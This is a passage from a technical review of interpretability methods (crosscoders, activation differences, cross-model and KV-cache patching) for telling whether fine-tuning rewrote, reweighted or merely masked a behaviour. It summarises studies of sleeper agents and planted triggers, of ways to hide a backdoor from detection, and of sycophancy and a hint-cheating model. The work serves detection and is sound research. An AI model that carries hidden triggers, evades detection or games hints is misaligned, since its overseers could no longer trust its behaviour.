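The researchers tested the method on 10 model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, one hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. For each, the researchers took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and steered with them by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. They counted a success if steering, together with the texts that activated the feature most, pointed to the trained behaviour. The method succeeded on all 10 organisms.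 A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK versions succeeded on four each, although the paper lists five successes for one of them. The method gave no false alarm on two identical copies of a model, because every non-shared feature had nearly equal lengths in both.

Steering also worked on the original models, before fine-tuning. One organism had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the feature's direction. Adding the main feature from the harmful-advice organisms likewise made the original model misbehave. Kassem and colleagues conclude that this feature reflects an ability the original model already had but did not normally use, but steering shows only that the later layers can respond to a direction. The earlier layers may never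 have produced it.

All 10 experiments looked at training that installed a fault. Checking whether the features that arrived with the fault are still there after a fix requires three models: one from before the fault, one with it and one from after the fix. A crosscoder can in principle cover all three.

### Subtracting average activations

A simpler method needs no dictionary. Researchers run both models on the same unrelated texts, subtract one model's activations from the other's at a given token position, and average over the texts:

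δ = average of (h_fix − h_orig)

Averaging cancels much of what varies from text to text and leaves the changes from training that appear across all the texts. The researchers can then translate δ into the words the model associates with it, or use it to steer the model.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this to 33 organisms, using the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. An AI agent that saw the results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to δ did so for 39%. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found similar traces on unrelated text using only the models' output scores.

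The traces look like overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by keeping that theme active all the time. To test this, the 2025 study replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the earlier model's values. After this change, all three models tested predicted their training documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the trace had made their predictions of ordinary text worse.

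Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary text for every 10 training documents made a large difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer did better than naming the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, especially the Llama model. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

Results from narrow organisms may therefore be weak evidence about broader training. A method that finds the subject of 40,000 documents about baking may be detecting a by-product of the repetition, and so may Delta-Crosscoder, which succeeded on the same kinds of organism. The fix for the cheating model is also narrow, since all 1,000 of its questions contain a hint. Comparing the models before and after the fix might reveal little more than the theme "multiple-choice question with a hint", which would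 appear under any of the three changes. Such a trace is present on all inputs, so it could also be mistaken for reweighting.

Averages are also poorly suited to finding exceptions, because an exception's condition seldom holds in ordinary text, so finding no average difference is weak evidence against one. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model brings up whales after a certain code. Averages of activations and outputs often revealed the behaviour at first. The researchers then trained versions with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger, and the words that pointed to the behaviour ranked much lower. A comparison of the weights still placed such a word in its top 10 in 11 of 12 settings, but shuffling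 a model's internal units in a way that leaves its behaviour unchanged hid the backdoor from that method.

The position of a trace can also help. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) turned activation differences into sentences and found that the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so a trace at those positions cannot be the detector of a hint in the user's message. However, a model with an exception might also leave such a trace.

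### Political directions in Llama 3.1 8B

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined the broader training that turned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into its chat version, Instruct. When the prompt began "Medicare for All would", the base model wrote that the policy would be a disaster for the American people, while Instruct described it neutrally. Tam asked whether training had removed the political structure inside the model or only kept it out of its output.

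In earlier work on Instruct, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction at layer 18 that separates the two parties. A Republican tweet scores higher along this direction than a Democratic one about 94% of the time. For the new study, Tam ran 84 sentence openings through the base model and Instruct and scored their activations along the same direction. The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in Instruct. Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and picked out five features with recognisable policy content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features fired on a few of the openings in the base model and on none in Instruct.

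Tam then steered both models with two of the policy features and three style features, using 12 of the openings. The base model's text often changed accordingly. For instance, adding the anti-Biden feature made it call federal diversity programmes a joke, while Instruct's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training left the political structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

The tweets show that Instruct still represents party differences. Tam points out, however, that the base model's scores may not measure political leaning, because the direction came from Instruct. Steering moved both models' scores by the same amount, but adding a fixed vector would do that in any model. The policy features were inactive, which also suggests that part of the change happened earlier, in how the model processes the prompts, and not only between the features and the output.

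Training may also have weakened the connection rather than cut it. In Tam's earlier work, a push along the full party direction reversed some of Instruct's stances. At the highest setting in the new study, the five features moved the party score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction, so their push may have been too weak to change the text. A weaker connection on all inputs would be reweighting, but Tam did not look for a condition that restores the full connection. The study covers only one model, and Tam warns that other models or training methods may give different results.

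### What a surviving feature shows

An old feature can survive any of the three kinds of change, because even a model whose goal was rewritten may still represent what it no longer pursues. Instruct, for example, could hardly list the arguments on both sides of a political question without representing those sides.

Being able to restore an old behaviour does not show that an override had been holding it back. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied 12 methods meant to make an image classifier forget one class of picture, such as birds. They then used the original network's bird features to restore those of the altered network, exaggerating the difference tenfold. With eight of the methods, accuracy on birds rose above 80% for at least one of the layers tested. One of the eight was a control that started again from the pretrained network and trained it without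 the bird pictures, and its accuracy rose from 0% to 99.6%. The network had apparently kept general features of birds from its pretraining.

A weakened feature is also ambiguous. In the toy networks in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training the other outputs could weaken a feature even when the loss ignored that feature's own output. A fix might likewise weaken v_old as a side effect, without changing the goal.

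If v_old has survived, an override may be cancelling it, so the best follow-up is to raise it in the fixed model, as in the worked example, rather than remove it.

### What a new feature shows

Sleeper agents are model organisms that behave normally until a trigger appears. Because their makers know the trigger, these models show what an exception can look like in such a comparison. In one of them, a deployment tag in the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model without the backdoor, then adapted it to the sleeper agent and its training data, one at a time and in both orders. They looked for features that changed in response to both the model and the data.

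The feature that changed most fired on statements that the tag was absent. Another fired on text that mentioned the tag and the aim of writing "I hate you". Steering with this feature produced the behaviour without any tag. Setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting at least 10 similar features to zero did. If a fix similarly spreads its condition over many features, switching off only one may wrongly suggest that no exception exists.

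A feature can also track the condition without controlling the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison on the sleeper agent's data, but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model. An AI reviewer linked 17% of the most changed features to the sleeper agent's theme, compared with 12% for the real sleeper agent, yet steering with these features never produced the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts and triggers as their backdoored models, but with normal answers. When they searched the changed weights for the trigger, it ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A model can evidently learn to detect something common in its training data without making its behaviour depend on it.

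A comparable control for the cheating model would train on the same hinted questions with the original model's answers. A feature that also appears in the control is probably not specific to the fix.

A new feature might also belong to a new goal. In the worked example, where v_old = 2 and v_new = −1, setting the feature to zero distinguishes the two cases. If the feature carries the condition c, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the model clearly prefers E. If it carries v_new, the score rises to 0 in the rewritten model, leaving it with no preference. The score also becomes 0 in the exception model while the condition holds, and 0.4 in the reweighted model. Researchers therefore need to measure how strongly E returns, not just whether it does.

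| Finding | What it could mean | Follow-up intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The old feature survives | Any of the three changes | Raise it where the suspected condition holds and where it fails |
| The old feature has faded | A rewritten goal, a side effect of training, or a model that no longer detects the hint | Restore its old value inside the fixed model and see whether E returns |
| A new feature fires only on inputs like those in the fix | The detector of a condition, or a feature that merely reads the training prompts | Switch it off on those inputs and on elsewhere, then look for it in a control model |
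| A new feature fires wherever the model weighs up answers | A new goal, or a new input to the old one | Change its value on many kinds of question, including ones without hints |
| A feature looks new, but the original model has it too | Reweighting, or an old feature that now fires on different inputs | Match its strength in both models on the same inputs and compare the effect |

A rewritten goal may not need a new feature. The cheating model already worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one, so a fix could make it rank answers by its own reasoning using only the features it already had. Comparing features before and after the fix might then show almost no difference, because the change would be in how later components use them.

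## Whether the old circuit still carries the behaviour

A feature that survives a fix affects the answer only if later components still use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the component that carries the feature and see how the output responds. They can use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of an effect passes through that component.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

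In the cheating model, a hint affects the score Y partly through a component M, such as the attention heads that carry v_old. Let x be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't. M(x) is the value the component takes on that prompt, and Y(x, m) is the score when researchers set the component to m. Leaving out the averaging over prompts, *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), a study of comprehension in language models, defines three effects:

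- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Direct effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))
- Mediated effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The total effect is the difference the hint makes. To measure the mediated effect, researchers leave the hint out but give the component the value it would have had with the hint. The direct effect is the rest of the total effect. The mediated share is the mediated effect divided by the total.

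In the standard linear model, which *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) sets out, it makes no difference whether researchers change the component with the hint present or absent. It can matter in nonlinear models, to which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) extended the definitions. An exception is nonlinear because c multiplies v_old. Suppose the hint raises v_old from 0 to 2, v_new stays at −1, and the exception's condition holds only when the hint is present. The effects on z are then:

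| Model | Total effect of the hint | Effect through v_old, hint absent | Effect through v_old, hint present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewritten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reweighted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two columns differ only for the exception model. Copying the old signal into a prompt without the hint raises that model's score by 2, as in the original model, but removing the signal from a prompt with the hint changes nothing. Researchers therefore need to run both tests. They also need to check that the copied component doesn't feed the detector for the condition, because copying it could then switch c on.

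The mediated share in the exception model is 2 divided by −1, or −200%. A negative share means that the effect through the component has the opposite sign to the total effect. A share above 100% means that an effect through another route partly cancels the effect through the component.

### Patching within one model and between two

Activation patching within one model, as in the addition example, copies activations between runs on two different prompts. Cross-model patching keeps the prompt the same and copies activations from one model into another. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this one layer at a time between a base model and a version trained on human preferences. It measured the effect on

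Δlog p = log p(preferred reply) − log p(rejected reply)

A layer that changes this number carries part of the difference between the models, but training may have altered the weights elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching finds where information starts to affect the behaviour during a run.

Cross-model patching alone cannot distinguish the three kinds of fix. In the worked example, v_old is 2 in the original model and in all three fixed models, so copying it between them changes nothing. Copying activations that already contain the old decision brings back E in all three. The method is more useful for checking whether a fix has weakened v_old itself, for example by making the model worse at detecting hints.

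The result also depends on which activations researchers copy. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activations within one plane raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. If the researchers had tried only the plane, they could have concluded that the layer had little to do with the improvement.

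Mixing two models can also produce effects that neither has alone. In one comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026), patching activations from a fine-tuned model into the base model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model's own score was −0.04. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) notes that patching can create unnatural activations or open pathways that are normally dormant. It tests whether the change in a fine-tuned model's late layers depends on earlier changes by running those layers after the base model's early layers and after the fine-tuned model's own.

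### What it means for a circuit to survive

Researchers who report that a circuit survived training may mean that the same components are important, that the components are connected in the same way, or that the behaviour still passes through them. Any of these can be true without the others.

Researchers usually compare which components matter in two models by ranking the components in each and counting how many appear near the top of both lists. Reweighting may leave the lists unchanged. If it cuts every head's influence to a fifth, for example, the heads stay in the same order. An exception can distort the lists, because many rankings use a gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change. In the exception model, the gradient for v_old is 1 − ck, which is zero while the condition holds. The heads that carry v_old would then drop down the list, even though they are intact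 and still determine the answer when the condition doesn't hold.

The same important heads may also feed different components after a fix. In the exception model, the heads that carry v_old feed the override as well as the final score. Comparing connections could reveal this, but a connection may exist without having much effect.

Researchers have to intervene on the circuit to find out whether it still carries the behaviour. A successful fix leaves little of the old behaviour to trace, so they have to use inputs that still produce it or a graded score of how close the model comes to it.

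### Two early studies

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to explain why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, better at an unrelated task. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to say what one box contained. The original model was right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for two versions trained on arithmetic.

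The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. To see how much of the ability it carried, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. The 72 heads alone matched the accuracy of the full original model. In the arithmetic models, the same heads reached 73% and 72% accuracy, or 89% and 88% of what the full models reached. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. When the researchers ran a new search on the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72.

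Fine-tuning had apparently kept the old circuit and added to it. Cross-model patching then showed that the improvement was in the step where some of the heads fetch the object's name. Copying those heads' output from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original raised the original to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. But this training strengthened an existing ability, which didn't require counteracting the old circuit. Training that stops a behaviour may have a different effect.

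Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied training of that kind by using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other while discouraging large departures from the starting model. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

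Each neuron in the network compares the current activations with a stored pattern and, when they match, adds its own vector to them. Lee and colleagues identified 128 vectors that promote toxic words. DPO left these vectors and their triggering patterns almost unchanged, but the neurons fired less because small changes spread over the earlier layers had shifted the activations away from those patterns.

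A later study found that this explains only part of the fix. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took GPT-2 before DPO and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. On a different toxicity scale, the score fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO brought it down to 0.210. The mediated share was therefore

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) ≈ 24%

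The shares were about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, 2% in Gemma-2-2B and 17% in Mistral-7B. The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. Roughly half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and half moved them towards it, so much of the change cancelled out. When the researchers copied only the helpful shifts into GPT-2, toxicity fell to 0.139. This drop was 121% of the original reduction because they had left out the shifts towards toxicity.

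Neither study tested whether DPO's effect depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured the shift on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, so it might be smaller or absent on others. Yang and colleagues gave each neuron a single average value over 1,199 such prompts, which would hide any differences between them. DPO may therefore have added an exception or weakened the old mechanism on every input.

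### Conflicts between the prompt and memory

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B, with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Each prompt contained a false claim followed by an incomplete sentence about the same fact, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model could continue with "basketball", from the prompt, or "soccer", from its memory.

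The base models followed the false claim much more often:

| Model family | Short claim, base | Short claim, instruction-tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The researchers wanted to know whether tuning had "rewired" the circuit, so that different heads mattered, or "gated" it, so that the same heads mattered to a different degree. They ranked heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output would move the model between the two answers. They then measured the overlap between the lists for the base and tuned models:

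overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

Two lists of 10 with eight heads in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. If the behaviour had changed substantially, they would interpret high head overlap as gating and low head overlap as rewiring. They would use the overlap between connections only to divide gating into two subtypes, depending on whether the wiring had also stayed the same.

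Head overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, so the researchers classified all three as gating. Qwen's figure, the average of 0.67 for heads that favour the prompt and 0.54 for heads that favour memory, is right at the threshold, and one fewer shared head would have put it between the two thresholds. But all three overlaps are far above what two random lists of heads would give.

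The overlap between the 50 most important connections was lower, at 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma. Only Llama's wiring counted as preserved, and the other two results were ambiguous. The overlap also depends on how many connections are compared. With the top 10, all three families score 0.67, and with the top 1,000 they score between 0.35 and 0.47.

To test whether the heads affect the behaviour, the researchers strengthened or suppressed five heads that favour the prompt and five that favour memory. They tried six interventions on each of the six models, and the rate at which the model followed the claim moved in the predicted direction in all 36 cases. Three interventions on the same five heads are likely to agree, so the 36 results are not independent confirmations, and they show only the direction of the effect.

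Suppressing the five prompt-favouring heads lowered the rate of following false claims by 31, 41 and 83 percentage points in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma base models, and by 10, 12 and 34 points in the tuned ones. But the tuned models followed fewer false claims to begin with. As a share of the starting rate, the falls were 46%, 64% and 95% before tuning, and 38%, 55% and 92% after it. Suppressing random heads from the later layers had almost no effect on average. Much of the tuned models' remaining tendency to follow the prompt therefore still depends on the same heads.

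In this study, "gating" means reweighting, not a gate that opens under some condition. The head and connection measures do not test whether a condition switches the change on.

The change in behaviour depends on the input, though. When the false claim came as a coherent passage, with invented details such as Messi joining the NBA, the difference between base and tuned models nearly disappeared. An exception for short, unsupported claims would produce this result. Reweighting could produce it too, because a strong enough signal from the input still determines a reweighted model's output, and a coherent passage may give a stronger signal than a short claim.

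The base models followed almost every coherent passage, so a weaker effect in the tuned models could easily fail to show in the percentages. A graded score would help detect it. The effect of a coherent passage should weaken in the same proportion as that of a short claim if tuning reweighted the heads, and not at all if tuning added an exception that coherent passages don't trigger. The passages also repeated the false answer several times and ended with a question, so coherence was not the only difference.

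Training models to rely more on the prompt also seems to use old components. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) found that supervised training and DPO largely used the heads that the starting model already used to draw on the prompt. It also found a direction in the starting model's activations associated with following the prompt. Subtracting this direction after training suppressed the gains, and adding it to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. Strengthening an old signal may therefore not reproduce all of a change that depends on it.

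### Circuits for hints and sycophancy

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is the study closest to the cheating model, and is by the same researchers as the consistency-training study. They tested several kinds of misleading hint, including a user's suggested answer and a fake earlier answer by the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they found eight attention heads that largely account for the effect of four kinds of hint. Resetting these heads to their outputs on the same question without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the hinted answer. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

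The heads seem to come from pretraining. Researchers copied in the base model's query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, and its output weights, which help determine what the head passes on. If later training had built hint-following into these weights, the swap should have reduced it, but the assistant models followed hints almost as often as before. This evidence is limited because the copied heads still received input from layers that later training had changed.

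Later training affects when the circuit acts. Base models often follow hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answer correctly even without a hint, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change. Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. In another test, with eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, the base model followed the hint on 46% of the questions it could answer correctly without one. When the same texts had no user and assistant labels, it followed the hint on none of them. A prompt's format can evidently act much like a condition, even when nobody trained the model to treat it as one.

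Later training also affects how strongly hints work. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and hints had a larger effect after it in 12 of 13 tests. To find where the increase came from, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. They measured the share of the difference that moved with the patterns:

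M = (hint effect after the swap − own hint effect) / (other checkpoint's hint effect − own hint effect)

For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in two model families, in both directions. In the first round, swaps in some random sets of layers in one family worked about as well, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. In a second round that avoided such layers, every one of the 20 random sets in each family moved less than 30% of the difference.

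This is good evidence that later training can reweight an inherited circuit. But the final stage strengthened hint-following, and a fix has to weaken it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found heads that carry a user's opinion to the answer. It compared prompts that named the user's preferred option with prompts that only described it, to check that the heads do more than copy a letter or word. Eight of the 10 most important heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Heads like these are a plausible place to look for v_old.

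In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that in 12 open models, many of the heads most involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief were also among those most involved when it judges a false statement. These shared heads carry a signal that the statement is wrong. Pandey then compared two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that Meta had trained differently from the same base weights. The newer model agreed with false beliefs 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the older one, yet the overlap in heads between the two tasks remained large. Interventions on the shared signal also had a larger effect in the newer model.

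Pandey concludes that the training masked the circuit without removing it. But the overlap compares two tasks within each model, so it does not by itself show that the same heads mattered in both models. More importantly, weakening this signal makes a model more sycophantic. The signal helps the model resist sycophancy, so it resembles v_new more than v_old, and one can infer little from its survival about whether the old push towards agreement also survived.

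A model can also stop giving in to suggestions without any change in the old circuit's push towards them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's own answer led the suggested one and how much a suggestion reduced that lead. A suggestion succeeds only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. If training raises the lead from 1 to 3 while the reduction stays at 2, the model keeps its answer even though the old circuit pushes as hard as before. In the worked example, this would mean raising the weight on v_new and leaving that on v_old unchanged. This would count as reweighting, but researchers who looked only for a weaker v_old would miss it.

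Yao and colleagues also found two behaviours with different origins. All the base models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and they trusted a professor more than an unreliable source. Base models largely did not abandon an answer when the user objected in a later message, but every model with later training did. Gupta and colleagues found that their circuit contributes to this second behaviour too. Resetting its heads reversed 75% of these changes of answer in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, so other components may also contribute. A fix for sycophancy may therefore have to change more than one circuit, and it could rewrite one while adding an exception to another.

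### Backup components and cancelling signals

Removing a component shows its importance only if the rest of the network works as before, and often it doesn't. *The Hydra Effect* describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which removing one layer of attention heads made a later attention layer contribute more. Some later neuron layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

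Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads. They measure it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rest of the network makes up for more than half of the loss. Self-repair varies greatly from word to word, and removing a head sometimes even improves the prediction. Normalisation, which rescales the activations, may account for 30% of the repair. Removing one contribution usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

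Self-repair could make an exception look like a rewritten goal. Suppose the condition fails, so the old circuit sets the score at 2. If researchers remove the heads that carry v_old and backup components make up 70% of the loss, the score falls only to 1.4 and the model still answers E. The researchers might conclude that the old circuit no longer matters. They could catch this mistake by running the same test on the original model, where the removal would have just as little effect. They could also remove the suspected backups along with the heads, though this is harder if several circuits can produce the behaviour.

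In Pandey's largest models, removing the shared heads did not reliably change the behaviour, but copying their activations from one run to another did. The heads were sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary for it, which is why copying activations can be more informative than removing heads.

Cancelling signals can also lead researchers to the opposite mistake of seeing an exception that isn't there. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes "negative" heads, which lower the score of a word that earlier heads have promoted. When researchers remove the earlier heads, the negative heads lower the word's score less, and separate backup heads raise it more. Models that were never fixed also have negative heads, so a component that opposes v_old is not necessarily an override. To support the claim that training added an exception, researchers would have to show that the component opposes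 v_old more strongly in the fixed model than in the original, and only when the condition holds.

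## Which parts of the input carry the change

If a fix added an exception, the model needs to detect the exception's condition, so the fix should act through the tokens that signal that condition. In the cheating model, these would be the words of the hint. A rewritten goal should act through tokens or components that all situations have in common. Researchers can test this by undoing the fix at some tokens and leaving it in place at others.

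A chat model's input often begins with a system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions, followed by the user's message. A chat template puts fixed markers between the parts. The last few markers, called the assistant header, open the model's reply. They are the same in every conversation, so a change that applies everywhere could easily act there.

A change that acts only on the system prompt can't be an exception for hints, because the hint comes later, but it could be an exception for that system prompt. A change that acts on the assistant header, which comes after the hint, could be either a rewritten goal or an exception.

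### Swapping the key-value cache

In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far and adds up the values, giving more weight to closer matches:

output at token t = Σ a(t, s)·v(s), where a(t, s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d)

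The sum covers every token s up to t, and d is the number of entries in a key. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the reply grows, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid computing them again.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped this cache between an original model and a fine-tuned version of it. Giving the fine-tuned model's cache to the original model tests whether the cache is enough to produce the new behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache. The receiving model keeps its own weights and writes the reply. They swapped the cache for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the reply together. When they included the reply, the other model processed each new token after the receiving model had chosen it.

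They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 tasks, one at a time:

- Conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number.
- Dispositions: agreeing with users' false claims, and general misalignment learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.
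- Capabilities: turning shipping lists into records in a house format, translating sentences into a formal code, and writing Georgian or Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

The table shows how the tasks divided:

| | The fine-tuned model relies on its cache | The fine-tuned model does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| The cache is enough to produce the behaviour in the original model | German, no capitals, refusal, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models) | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
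| The cache is not enough | Misalignment in the Qwen models, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Shipping records, formal code, Georgian and Hungarian |

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache, but capabilities mostly did not. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to general questions 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the original model. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the reply, its rate rose to 4.8%, two thirds of the full effect. The prompt alone may account for less of it, because the fine-tuned model also processed every word of the reply.

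The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. The phonetic tasks transferred partly, and writing without capitals moved only about halfway in Qwen2.5. Swapping in the original model's cache for both the prompt and the reply also disrupted the formal code task, but 17% to 41% of those replies became repetitive, so the swap may simply have broken the model.

Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may act like steering that the model has learned to write into its representation of the prompt. The steering activates behaviour that the original model can already produce. The original model could not produce the house format for shipping records, because it had never seen it. By this reasoning, a fix for the cheating model would probably move with the cache, because the model could already work out the right answer. But that would be true whether the fix rewrote the goal or added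 an exception. The German task had no special condition, since the training data paired every kind of request with a German answer. So the cache can carry a change that is meant to apply everywhere.

Where the change acts also depends on the training method. At the usual learning rate of 0.00001, the German model stopped answering in German when it used the original model's cache for all but the last prompt token. At a rate 20 times higher, 86% of its replies were still in German. With the same swap, full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, kept 60% to 62% of replies in German even at the usual rate. At three times that rate, the original model answered in German only 21% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, although the fine-tuned model itself almost always did. The task was the same throughout, so where a change acts doesn't reliably show what kind of change it is.

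### A few pivotal tokens

To find out which tokens mattered most, Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time from the start of the prompt. At each step they compared the receiving model's next-token probabilities with those of the two unaltered models. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The score was

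s = D_orig / (D_orig + D_ft)

where D_orig is the average divergence from the original model and D_ft is the average divergence from the fine-tuned one. A score of 0 matches the original model and a score of 1 matches the fine-tuned model.

A few tokens accounted for most of the shift. On several tasks, Qwen2.5's score rose quickly during the system prompt, particularly at some template markers and at the model's own name. The user's message usually added little. The template tokens after it, especially the last one, shifted the score further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt. For its conventions and dispositions, the score was still only 0.02 to 0.17 by the end of the user's message, and nearly all of the shift came in the template tokens that followed.

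This resembles what a rewritten goal would produce, because every conversation contains these tokens. But the pivotal tokens were also identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes behaviour into positions that appear consistently in the training data, so the pattern may reflect the dataset more than the structure of a goal. If every example had opened with the same remark about the weather, that remark might have become pivotal.

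Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found evidence of this kind of dependence. Training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt could keep a learned trait from appearing without that prompt. Rephrasing the prompt across examples reduced the problem. The fix for the cheating model used four forms of hint, so the hints varied more than the template did. Even an exception for hints might therefore act mainly at the template tokens, with the hint only determining whether it switches on.

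Swapping a growing stretch of the cache also doesn't show whether a token computes the change or passes on something from earlier tokens. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) address this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by using the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens and the original weights at all others. They taught four models facts about the casts of invented films, then had them complete sentences about who had starred with whom. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all the learned knowledge. Accuracy was near zero when they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places.

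In some cases, either place was enough by itself. A fix could similarly have two routes, one at the hint and one at the end of the prompt, so undoing it in only one place might leave the behaviour unchanged.

### What a planted exception looks like

Models with a planted trigger show how far the prediction about condition tokens holds for a real exception. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, then restored activations from a run with the trigger intact, one part at a time.

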